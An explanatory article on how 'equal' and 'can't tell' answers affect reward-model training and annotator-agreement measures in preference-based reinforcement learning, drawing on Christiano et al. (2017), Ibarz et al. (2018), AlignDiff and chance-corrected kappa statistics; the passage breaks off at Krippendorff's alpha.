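# Equal answers and annotator agreement in pairwise comparisons of agent behaviour

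## What a comparison label records and what "equal" can mean

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each step the agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. For many tasks, this function is hard to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to define good scrambling in terms of the robot's sensor readings. They instead showed people two short videos at a time, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers, which is now the usual protocol.

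Many interfaces let annotators answer "equal" when neither video looks better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual motive is to reduce noise by letting annotators avoid hard choices. Whether it does reduce noise depends on what annotators mean by "equal" and how the training program uses that answer.

### From the screen to the reward model

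Each video shows a clip (also called a "trajectory segment"), a short run of the agent's observations and actions. In the 2017 experiments, clips lasted one to two seconds. After the annotator answers, the program stores the two clips and a target, a pair of numbers that divides one unit of preference between the clips. A vote for clip 1 becomes (1, 0), a vote for clip 2 becomes (0, 1), and "equal" becomes (0.5, 0.5). If the annotator says they can't compare the clips, the program stores nothing.

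The reward model is a neural network that gives every step of a clip a score, r̂. To turn scores into a prediction about the annotator, Christiano and colleagues add them up over each clip and apply the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

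Here σ¹ and σ² are the clips, and o and a are the observation and action at step t. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the clips' total scores. Suppose the three steps in clip 1 score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, a total of 2.0, and those in clip 2 score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a total of 1.0. Then the predicted chance that the annotator prefers clip 1 is e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73.

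Training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small. With μ(1) and μ(2) for the two halves of the stored target, and p for the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1, the loss over the dataset D is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{D} \Big[\mu(1)\log p + \mu(2)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

A little calculus shows that each label pushes on the gap between the totals with a force of μ(1) minus the predicted probability. For the pair above:

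| Annotator's answer | Stored target | Loss | Push on the gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 | +0.27, wider |
| Clip 2 is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 | −0.73, towards reversal |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | −0.23, towards zero |
| Can't tell | none | none | none |

An equal label therefore trains the network to bring the two totals closer together. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the totals match, and the label then has no further effect. If the pair is discarded instead, the gap between its totals changes only through what the network learns from other pairs.

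Since (0.5, 0.5) amounts to half a vote for each clip, ten annotators who all answer "equal" give the reward model exactly the same training signal as ten who split five against five over which clip is better.

They look identical because the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome called "equal". In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the probabilities of the two strict preferences sum to one, so a tie has probability zero. The half-and-half target is a convention added to this two-outcome model. Some models give ties their own probability, but the two-outcome version remains standard, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still presents it alongside an option for "no discernible preference". In *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) keep the two-outcome model for strict preferences but give equal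 labels a separate loss, the squared difference between the two predicted rewards. Both losses push the predicted totals together, but the gradient with respect to the gap between them never exceeds one half in size under cross-entropy, whereas it grows in proportion to the gap under squared error.

### Three states behind one answer

A single "Can't decide" button can cover many different cases. In an experiment in *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people a reference video of a four-legged robot walking at the target height of 45 cm with its body level. Two candidate videos played below it, and the participants chose "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide". In the candidate videos, the robot's height ranged from 29 to 61 cm and its body tilted by up to 8 degrees either way.

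Two clips may show a robot at different heights, 37 cm in one and 53 cm in the other, but level in both. The clips are visibly different, yet the robot misses the target height by 8 cm in each. An annotator who answers "equal" here *values the clips alike*. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent must steer a ball to a central area. Two runs follow different paths away from it, and both fail and earn zero true reward.

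Suppose one clip shows a level robot at 53 cm and the other shows a robot at exactly 45 cm that tilts by 4 degrees. Each error is one fifth of the range that Kadokawa and colleagues use to scale that feature, so the clips score equally under their formula. The clips *differ in ways that cancel out*. But the researchers told participants to consider both features and let them set their own priorities, and someone who minds tilt more than height would clearly prefer the level robot.

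Finally, an annotator may answer "equal" when one robot is better but the *difference is too small to see*. This could happen with robots at 45 and 46 cm, a closer pair than any in the study.

An equal label pulls the two clips' reward totals together, which is right when the annotator values the clips alike. When the clips have different merits that cancel out, it is right for that annotator but perhaps wrong for the next. Differences the annotator can't see cause a subtler problem because they add up. A person may judge 45 cm equal to 46, 46 equal to 47, and so on, yet clearly prefer 45 to 50. A chain of equal labels still pulls the totals for 45 and 50 together. A difference that looks small can also be large in reward. For example, a gripper that misses a handle by a few millimetres fails to grasp it.

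The results of the robot experiment cannot separate these states. When the two robots were closest to being equally far from the target, participants chose "Can't decide" about 60% of the time, and the share fell to zero once the difference passed 0.4 on the researchers' scale. That scale measures how much nearer one robot is to the target, so pairs of equal worth and pairs with cancelling errors both get the lowest scores, however different they look.

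An annotator who answers "can't tell" has no verdict to report, perhaps because the clip is confusing or the important part is out of view. Knox and colleagues gave their participants separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell" and excluded the "can't tell" answers, though they note that one might try to extract information from them. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the option to avoid a choice may stand for incomparability, uncertainty or perceived similarity, but researchers commonly read all three as "equally preferable". *RIME* (2024) defines (0.5, 0.5) as equally preferable, while *SENIOR* (2025) defines it as "incomparable". Kadokawa and colleagues store 0.5 for both meanings, then leave those pairs out of the reward model's loss and use them to train a second network that predicts which pairs people can tell apart. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise skip pairs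 that are "too similar to compare" when they fit the reward. Pressing the middle button may therefore pull the two clips' reward totals together or have no effect on them, and the annotator would have no way of knowing which.

Conversely, the formula can yield a tie where people see none. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which each step subtracts 1 point. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first. They collected 1,812 answers from 50 people in a delivery game and found that summed reward predicted the answers with a loss of 0.62, against 0.69 for a coin flip. A model based on regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions, had a loss of 0.57. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still assumes summed reward, although people also weigh the state in which a clip ends. Its preference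 formula adds an estimated value for that state.

### Three sources of label noise

Label noise is the part of the labels that does not reflect the quality the annotator was asked to judge. It has at least three sources, and an equal button affects them very differently.

*Slips* are wrong key presses and lapses of attention. They can happen even on obvious pairs, and an equal button does not help with them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction of 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human annotators made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated errors at those rates made little difference in most games but seriously reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

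An equal option might help with *guesses on close pairs*. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare clips with various differences in true reward and found that their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, whose prediction approaches 0.5 as the totals converge. The guesses average out over many annotators, but not over one or two. When the totals are level, a forced guess pushes them apart with a force of 0.5 in a random direction, whereas an equal label leaves them unchanged. However, an equal label loses information whenever the annotator's hunch was better than chance. In the four-legged robot experiment, people who stated a preference were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, but they had chosen which pairs to answer, so the figure does not show how well they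 would have guessed on the rest.

Letting annotators skip unclear pairs does not stop them from guessing, either. Mu, Hu and colleagues allowed skipping in a walking task. When an existing method, OPRL, selected the pairs, annotators answered 53% of them, and only 67% of those answers matched the true reward. When CLARIFY selected pairs for clarity, annotators answered 63%, and 87% of those answers matched. The samples were small, with 100 labels per run over three runs.

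*Different standards* are the hardest to treat as noise, because each annotator may be answering carefully and consistently. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people judged robot-hand movements. Most of their scores followed the overall trend, but some did not. Each person saw a different random sample of clips, which may explain part of the divergence. Knox and colleagues faced a cruder version of the problem and dropped 58 of their 143 participants for scoring poorly on a comprehension test, and another 35 for preferring driving into a sheep over not doing so. They took the sheep answers as a sign of poor understanding or inattention, which a single label cannot tell apart.

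Even one person's standard may change over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that the same evaluator sometimes gave very different feedback on nearly identical behaviour at different moments. Those evaluators rated behaviour in real time, without a second clip for comparison, so the problem is probably milder in pairwise comparisons.

### Why close pairs become common

This matters because training tends to produce more hard pairs. Each new version of the agent is a small update of the last, so its behaviour stays close to what came before, which Kadokawa and colleagues call policy bias. As the agent settles on a competent way of doing the task, two clips of it increasingly show the same thing done about equally well. The dexterous manipulation study reports a related pattern in its reward models, whose comparisons of pairs became more neutral over successive rounds of training.

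The usual way of choosing pairs adds to the problem because it tends to favour pairs that are hard to tell apart. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent annotators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Mu, Luan and colleagues proved that, if the models' errors are equally large for all clips, disagreement rises as the true totals converge. This is because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where a small error in a total shifts the prediction about fourteen times as much as at a gap of 4. In a simulated hammering task, Mu, Hu and colleagues found that a scripted annotator (a program that labels from the true reward) could clearly distinguish 13% of the pairs chosen by OPRL, which selects by disagreement, compared with 50% for a plain baseline.

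Weak agents can produce ties too. In the ball-steering task of Liu and colleagues, more than 95% of the scripted labels were "equal".

### Two questions for anyone who adds the button

Published results differ on whether the equal option makes a better reward model. Liu and colleagues added their squared-error term to four existing methods and report an average gain of 27% across eight tasks, leaving out two tasks with extreme gains. Their annotators were scripts, which answer "equal" exactly when the true rewards are close. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) found that agents did better after the researchers removed the equal labels. Its labels came from an AI model that looks at images, which may often have answered "equal" because it could not determine which behaviour was better. That study also trained the agent directly on the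 labels, without a reward model, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other. They suggest that the value of an equal label depends on who gave it and why.

An agreement percentage needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a language-model project in which researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, and with their paid labellers on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. Random answers would have matched 25% of the time. Adding an "equal" option changes this chance rate. Researchers must also decide how to count a pair when one annotator answers "equal" and another picks the left clip. They can count it as a disagreement, count it as half a disagreement, or drop the pair. Statistical coefficients that correct for chance still require this decision first.

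## The 2017 study that offered "tie" and "can't tell"

Most annotators in the 2017 study were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues gave them a short description of each task and then several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and about 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. Annotators took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

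The contractors answered with the arrow keys. Left and right picked a clip, up meant "tie" and down meant "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and a "can't tell" left no record.

The researchers chose the clip length based on how long annotators took to answer. People needed a while to understand what was going on even in a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew in proportion to the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportion held. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per comparison, but less useful per frame. They would presumably also have produced fewer ties, since more happens in them that annotators could use to tell two clips apart.

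### Instructions that settle ties in advance

The researchers asked contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. The condition for pressing "tie" was that both clips "look about the same to you". In the body of the paper, however, the same answer means that the clips are "equally good". A robot that falls forwards and one that falls backwards look quite different and may be equally bad. Contractors had no general rule for such pairs, but they did have a guide to each robot:

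| Robot | What to judge | What to do with close or awkward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | Movement of the robot's centre to the right | If roughly tied, prefer the higher centre |
| Ant | Standing upright or, failing that, height of the centre | If both or neither are upright, prefer the one moving faster to the right |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | Speed to the right | No tiebreaker |
| Reacher | Closeness of the arm to a target | A middling distance throughout beats near for a while and far for a while |
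| Pendulum | Pointing roughly upwards | Expect many ties and many "can't tells" |
| Double pendulum | Both pendulums up, cart near the centre | A middling height throughout beats high for a while and low for a while |

The tiebreakers for Hopper, Walker and Ant settled many comparisons that might otherwise have been ties. They also stopped different merits from cancelling out. On the Hopper task, for example, the contractor considered height only when the distances were about level. But each contractor still had to decide how close counted as "roughly tied".

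That vagueness can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose a contractor treats two Hopper clips as roughly tied when the distances differ by less than 5 cm, and then prefers the one where the robot's centre is higher. The robot moves 10 cm in clip A, 14 cm in clip B and 18 cm in clip C, and its centre is highest in A and lowest in C. A beats B and B beats C on height, but C beats A on distance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit to these three labels gives all three clips the same total reward, as three ties would have done. Such cycles may have been rare, and where height does indicate better hopping, a tiebreaker adds information that a tie would lose. The paper does not report how often contractors needed a tiebreaker.

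The rule for Reacher is a different kind of tiebreaker. If the true reward added up the distance to the target at each step, a clip with the arm at a steady, medium distance could earn the same total as one with the arm near the target and then far from it. A contractor who followed the instructions would still prefer the steady clip.

Pendulum was the only task where the researchers told contractors to expect "a lot of ties", which would occur when the pendulum had fallen in both clips. These ties are probably sound labels, since one fallen pendulum is about as bad as another. The "can't tell" answers are more problematic, because contractors were to give them when the pendulum had gone off the side of the screen. That is itself a failure of control, and discarding the answers removes evidence of it. The researchers recovered some of this evidence by adding a rule that contractors should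 prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one that was out of sight.

For Atari, contractors first had to play the game themselves for five minutes. They then received a line or two on good and bad events, such as shooting enemy ships (good) and getting shot (very bad), and were told to ignore how many lives the agent had left or what level it had reached. The researchers asked them to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused. In a short list of questions and answers, the researchers explained that contractors could treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began, but that a clip showing the death was definitely bad. Contractors could then give a normal answer for some pairs they might otherwise have marked "can't tell".

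The instructions thus considerably narrowed the use of both middle buttons, and anyone who copies the four buttons without the instructions may get a different mix of answers. OpenAI announced an open-source version of the interface in *Gathering human feedback*. According to its documentation, *rl-teacher*, users should choose the clip that shows better behaviour "for whatever you are trying to teach", and press "Can't tell" if the screen is blank because a clip has not loaded, so the button also covers technical faults.

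### One answer in ten at random

The researchers' reason for assuming 10% random answers was that people make errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, who used the same assumption in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write it as

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

where P̂ is the plain Bradley-Terry prediction. The 0.05 is half of the 10%, because a random answer picks each clip half the time. For a very large difference in reward, P̂ approaches 1, which gives the cap of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 mentioned earlier.

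Indecision on close pairs, by contrast, decreases as the gap between the totals grows, and the Bradley-Terry curve already describes it. The next table compares the two models at four gap sizes. A "push" is how strongly one label moves the gap, as in the earlier worked example. A "wrong answer" is a vote for the clip with the lower predicted total.

| Gap | Prediction, plain | Prediction, adjusted | Push of a wrong answer, plain / adjusted | Push of an equal label, plain / adjusted |
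|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.94996 | 1.00 / 0.0008 | 0.50 / 0.0004 |

(At a gap of 0 neither clip is ahead, so the push there is that of a vote for either one.)

The assumption that some answers are random doesn't change the prediction when the gap is zero, so it doesn't help with annotators who hesitate over close pairs. It matters when an annotator makes a mistake on an obvious pair. That label affects the plain model about as much as any label can, but it has almost no effect on the adjusted model, which accounts for it as a random answer.

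Equal labels get the same treatment, which is less obviously desirable. If the reward model scores two clips 10 points apart and the annotator calls them a tie, the label hardly changes the model. That is fine if the annotator chose the tie by mistake, but if the annotator is right and the reward model is badly wrong, the correction has to come from other pairs.

Knox and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper does not explain where the 10% came from, and in an appendix they fit the rate to their own data instead. Christiano and colleagues also did not test what happens without the assumption. Matthew Rahtz's reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, offered the same four answers and used the plain model to train a racing agent in the game Enduro from human preferences. Rahtz left the assumption out because it seemed impossible to implement in a way that would affect the gradients.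 The form above does affect them, as the table shows, but the reproduction suggests that the assumption is not necessary for simple tasks.

If two annotators each answer at random 10% of the time, as assumed, each is wrong on 5% of obvious pairs, so they disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of them. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25%, a figure it takes from work on language models. If the rate for video comparisons is similar, random answers explain well under half of the disagreement, and the rest has to come from close pairs or different standards. Some later scripted annotators simulate random errors and errors on close pairs separately. The one in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) answers less reliably as the rewards get closer, and then flips each strict answer with a fixed probability.

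### Ties "as long as they are not too common"

The paper explicitly discusses the value of ties only once, in a footnote about the scripted annotator. The script answered "equal" only when both clips had earned the same true reward. In Atari games where points are scarce, both clips often earned nothing. Christiano and colleagues write that such ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that ties give the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common".

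They credit clips with keeping the number down. Suppose, for example, that a game awards a point on one step in fifty, independently of the other steps. Two single steps then both score zero 96% of the time, while two 25-step Atari clips both score zero only 36% of the time.

An equal label on two Pong clips in which nobody scores trains the reward model to give both the same total reward, even though the ball and paddles are in different places. This discourages the model from assigning reward to details that happened to be on screen when someone won a point. But ties don't show which outcomes are better. If every label were a tie, a reward function that gave all clips the same total would fit perfectly, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. On Atari, the researchers trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. If 90% of those were ties, 300 would be left to train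 it to reward scoring.

The footnote gives no threshold for "too common" and no experiment to support the claim. It also concerns ties that are correct by construction, whereas a contractor's tie between clips that looked about the same may be wrong.

### What a human label was worth

On the eight robot tasks, the researchers compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one, except on Ant, where human labels did significantly better. This was apparently because the instructions told annotators to put standing upright first, which guided the agent more effectively than the similar bonus in the task's own reward function. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the written instructions as well as the annotators' accuracy. For Reacher and Cheetah, one of the authors gave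 the human answers.

On Atari, agents trained on 5,500 human answers per game mostly performed similarly to or slightly worse than agents trained on as many scripted labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels, or 3,300. But in Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, by contrast, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score with the same learning algorithm. Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted curves average three runs on Atari and five on the robots, so small differences are weak evidence.

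Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall on Atari: human error, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven labelling rate, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. They list these possible causes in the preprint, but give the 40% figure without them in the conference version.

The paper has no data that could distinguish these causes. It reports no agreement figure and does not mention showing the same pair to two people, which would be needed to calculate one. Contractors signed up for time slots and labelled whatever clips the agent had recently produced. If one contractor used "tie" more freely than the next, the change of contractor would have coincided with a change in the agent's behaviour, and the labels alone could not separate the two effects. The researchers say that people gave consistent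 comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which was their main reason for using comparisons, but they give no figure for this.

The discarded "can't tell" answers could be a further cause, since the script never gave that answer. If the 5,500 counts every pair a contractor saw, the human runs had fewer stored labels than the scripted runs they were compared with. The paper does not report how often people chose "tie" or "can't tell".

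The researchers also never tested their method without the tie option or with the ties discarded. They changed other parts one at a time: they picked pairs at random, trained a single reward model instead of several, collected all the labels at the start, dropped one form of regularisation, cut the clips to a single frame, and replaced comparisons with true totals. All of these tests used scripted labels, so removing ties from them would not have shown what human ties contribute. The study shows that agents can learn from human answers collected with a tie button, but not whether they would have learned better or worse under forced choice, or whether the contractors agreed with one another more often because they could call a tie.

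### Indifferent answers in the Atari follow-up

In the 2018 study, contractors had the same four answers and the same instruction to judge only what they could see. The study added expert demonstrations, used nine Atari games and included a closer analysis of the labels, though mostly of scripted ones.

A reward model's average loss depends partly on the share of ties in its labels. Even a perfect prediction for a tie has a loss of 0.69, so the average can't fall below 0.69 times that share. If 60% of the labels are ties, the minimum is 0.42 and a loss of 0.45 is excellent, though it would be mediocre if there were no ties. Ibarz and colleagues found that the share of ties varied widely between games and was high in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. In both games, the loss stayed fairly close to the minimum, so the reward model had fitted its labels well.

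Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in either game. In Private Eye, adding preferences to the demonstrations made performance much worse unless the researchers also added pairs in which a demonstration was automatically labelled better than a clip of the agent. These extra pairs contain no ties, so the result fits the warning that ties must not be too common. But both games are also notoriously hard to explore. The researchers favour that explanation, and the experiment can't show which of the two is right.

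Enduro had the opposite problem. Its score rises continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips could differ by a point, and the script then recorded a strict preference. The loss was more than four times the floor, though part of that gap is an artefact, because with predictions capped at 0.95, even a correctly predicted strict answer adds 0.05 to the loss. The reward model failed to tell many of the similar clips apart but learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent played well. Strict labels on very close pairs therefore did no harm here, but the script's labels were all correct, and human guesses would not be. In comments published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer had asked whether many pairs had scores as close as 23 and 24, and whether the script was a reasonable stand-in for a person.

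In short stretches of Q\*bert, the reward model trained by the script distinguished an agent that had covered two tiles from one that had covered one, but the model trained by people did not. People may have called such pairs equal, guessed, or not cared about a one-tile difference. Across a thousand steps, both models matched the true score well.

Human and scripted labels gave similar results in most of the games. Human labels did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human mistake rate was between 5% and 10%. The reward model assumes that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which would make them wrong 5% of the time, the lower end of that range. A 10% mistake rate would require 20% random answers.

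It is unclear what the researchers counted as a mistake, however, and some of the contractors' answers were deliberate. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. A comparison with the game score would count both preferences as errors, even though a second contractor with the same priorities would have agreed with all of those answers.

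## AlignDiff: how "equal" answers change the agreement figure

*AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reported agreement between annotators both with and without "equal" counted as an answer. Agreement was 12 to 18 percentage points higher without it, depending on what people were judging. Christiano and colleagues did not report how often two annotators gave the same answer.

AlignDiff lets a user adjust how a simulated robot moves, for example by asking for a faster walk or a lower torso. To train it, the researchers needed to know which of two clips showed more of each attribute. They recruited 100 crowd workers and gave each one 120 pairs of clips lasting about three seconds. For each pair showing Walker, a two-legged robot, workers answered five questions about speed, torso height, stride length, preference for one leg, and "humanness" (how closely the movement resembled a person's).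 They could answer "Left Side", "Equal" or "Right Side". There was no "can't tell" option, so "Equal" was also the natural answer for a confusing pair.

The instructions explained when to choose "equal" for only two of Walker's attributes. For torso height, workers were to choose it if it was hard to see which torso was higher. For leg preference, they were to choose it if the robot walked normally on both legs. But that rule describes one robot, and workers were comparing two, so if one walked normally and the other favoured its left leg, a worker could have justified either "equal" or a strict answer.

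### Three annotators and 100 pairs

No two workers had labelled the same pair, so the researchers could not use the original labels to measure how often workers agreed. They asked some workers to come back, and the three who accepted each labelled the same 100 randomly selected pairs. A pair counted as an agreement only if all three gave the same answer. For speed and torso height, the researchers also compared the crowd's labels with the simulator's own measurements.

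| Attribute | Three annotators, raw | Three annotators, masked | Match with simulator, raw | Match with simulator, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% | 85.55% | 96.96% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% | 84.25% | 98.16% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% | – | – |
| Leg preference | 79% | 97% | – | – |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% | – | – |

AlignDiff does not report how often people answered "equal", but the simulator columns allow an estimate. Two measured speeds are almost never identical, so an "equal" answer probably counted as a miss in the raw figure. In that case, the raw figure is the masked figure multiplied by the share of strict answers. Dividing 85.55 by 96.96 gives 88%, which implies that about 12% of the answers for speed were "equal". The same calculation gives about 14% for torso height. These estimates are too low if the researchers treated small measured differences as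 ties, because some "equal" answers would then have counted as hits.

On this reading, workers chose the wrong clip on only about 3% of all pairs for speed and 2% for torso height. Most of the gap between 85% and perfect agreement with the simulator comes from "equal" answers. If the workers had been forced to choose and had guessed at random on those pairs, they would have matched the simulator about 91% of the time on both attributes.

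We can make a similar inference for the three returning annotators, because their percentages refer to just 100 pairs. On speed, they were not unanimous on 16 pairs. If masking removed every pair on which at least one person answered "equal", a masked figure of 99% means that all three picked a clip but disagreed on at most one pair, so at least 15 of the 16 disagreements involved an "equal". By the same arithmetic, at most 2 of the 21 disagreements on leg preference did not involve an "equal", and at most 6 of 19 on stride length, 8 of 23 on torso height and 12 of 28 on humanness. The low number for leg preference fits the ambiguous instruction.

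Masking may also hide some direct contradictions. If one annotator answers "left", another "right" and the third "equal", the masked figure excludes the whole pair, even though two annotators disagreed about which clip was stronger.

### How far the figures can be trusted

A sample of 100 pairs supports only rough comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 90% for the raw figure of 84%, and about 63% to 80% for the raw figure of 72%. Humanness may well have lower agreement than speed, but the order of the other attributes could be due to chance. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from sampling pairs, and three other annotators might have produced quite different figures. These three had already labelled clips for the project and volunteered for more work, so they were probably more practised than the average worker, and perhaps more careful.

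The pairs may also have been easier to compare than usual. The Walker clips came from 32 agents that the researchers had trained with randomly chosen target speeds and heights, so two random clips would often have differed visibly. Clips from a single agent late in its training would be harder to tell apart.

Unanimity is a stricter standard than agreement between two annotators. If all three annotators agree on 84% of pairs, the average agreement between two of them lies between 84% and 89%, because two may still agree when the third does not. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of annotators. In *VINCIE-NExT* (2026), ten people compared edited videos and could call a tie. Two of them agreed 90.4% of the time on average, but all ten agreed on only 59.3% of the items.

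Dong and colleagues attribute the low agreement on humanness to its abstractness and to people's different criteria. In support, they note that their model needed more labels for this attribute. When they cut the training set from 3,200 labels to 800, the model's accuracy on unseen humanness labels fell from 87.6% to 79.3%, while its accuracy on the other attributes barely changed. With the full set, however, the model predicted humanness better than stride length (83.0%) or leg preference (82.4%), on which the annotators had agreed more often. Humanness was therefore not the hardest attribute to learn despite the low agreement, though it is unclear how the researchers scored predictions for pairs labelled "equal".

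### Masking leaves the easier pairs

People tend to answer "equal" when two options are close, so removing those answers leaves comparisons that are easier to judge. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measured this in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% among closely matched pairs. Excluding ties can remove a large share of the answers. In *HandWorldBench* (2026), which compares automatic scores with human preferences between generated videos of hands, 45% of the human answers on temporal coherence were ties. The benchmark reports the number of ties separately and excludes them from its agreement rate. Even without ties, the agreement rate for temporal coherence was the lowest of the six qualities measured.

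Masking also hides disagreement about which pairs are ties. Annotators in *MSBench* (2026), another benchmark for generated video, agreed 63.3% of the time with ties included and 77.0% without them. These figures fit a design in which three people judged each of the 30 shared pairs, which gives 90 comparisons between two people's answers. On that reading, 57 of the 90 comparisons matched, and 16 involved a tie that only one of the two people had called.

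*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar case in text annotation. Annotators in an earlier project reached a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of only 0.10 to 0.51. The researchers then kept the sentences on which most annotators agreed, settled some of the rest by discussion, and reported 0.35 to 0.67 for this easier set.

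### The same 100 answers, measured several ways

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and give these invented answers:

| | Annotator 2: left | Annotator 2: equal | Annotator 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: left** | 34 | 5 | 2 | 41 |
| **Annotator 1: equal** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| **Annotator 1: right** | 2 | 6 | 34 | 42 |
| **Total** | 42 | 17 | 41 | 100 |

They gave the same answer on 74 of the 100 pairs (34 + 6 + 34), so raw agreement is 74%. Masking removes the 28 pairs on which at least one of them answered "equal". They agreed on 68 of the remaining 72, or 94%.

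Neither percentage corrects for chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who answer at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Masking turns three options into two, which raises chance agreement as well as measured agreement. For three annotators who must be unanimous, as in AlignDiff, chance agreement rises from 11% to 25% if all options are equally likely.

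**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance when two annotators have judged the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here A_o is the raw agreement and A_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own answer frequencies but ignored the clips. In the example, A_e is 0.41 × 0.42 + 0.17 × 0.17 + 0.42 × 0.41 = 0.373. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.373)/(1 − 0.373) = 0.59, so the annotators achieved 59% of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

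This version penalizes "left" against "equal" as much as "left" against "right". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, each of the 22 pairs with one "equal" and one strict answer earns half a point. Observed agreement rises to 0.85 and expected agreement to 0.514, so weighted kappa is 0.69. Half a point also fits how the training program stores the labels, since (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With quadratic weights, a near miss earns three quarters of a point, and weighted kappa is 0.77.

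The weights place "equal" between "left" and "right". That is reasonable if the annotator judged the clips equally good, but not if they chose "equal" because they couldn't see what happened.

**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to more than two annotators, provided that every pair of clips receives the same number of answers. For each pair of clips, it takes the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. If three people answer "left", "left" and "equal", one of the three annotator pairs matches, so agreement is one third, whereas AlignDiff's unanimity rule would count it as zero. The formula averages these shares and corrects for chance using everyone's pooled answer frequencies. Artstein and Poesio point out that pooling makes it a generalisation of an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than of Cohen's kappa. In the invented example, Fleiss' kappa is also 0.59.

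**Krippendorff's alpha** is the most flexible of the four. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

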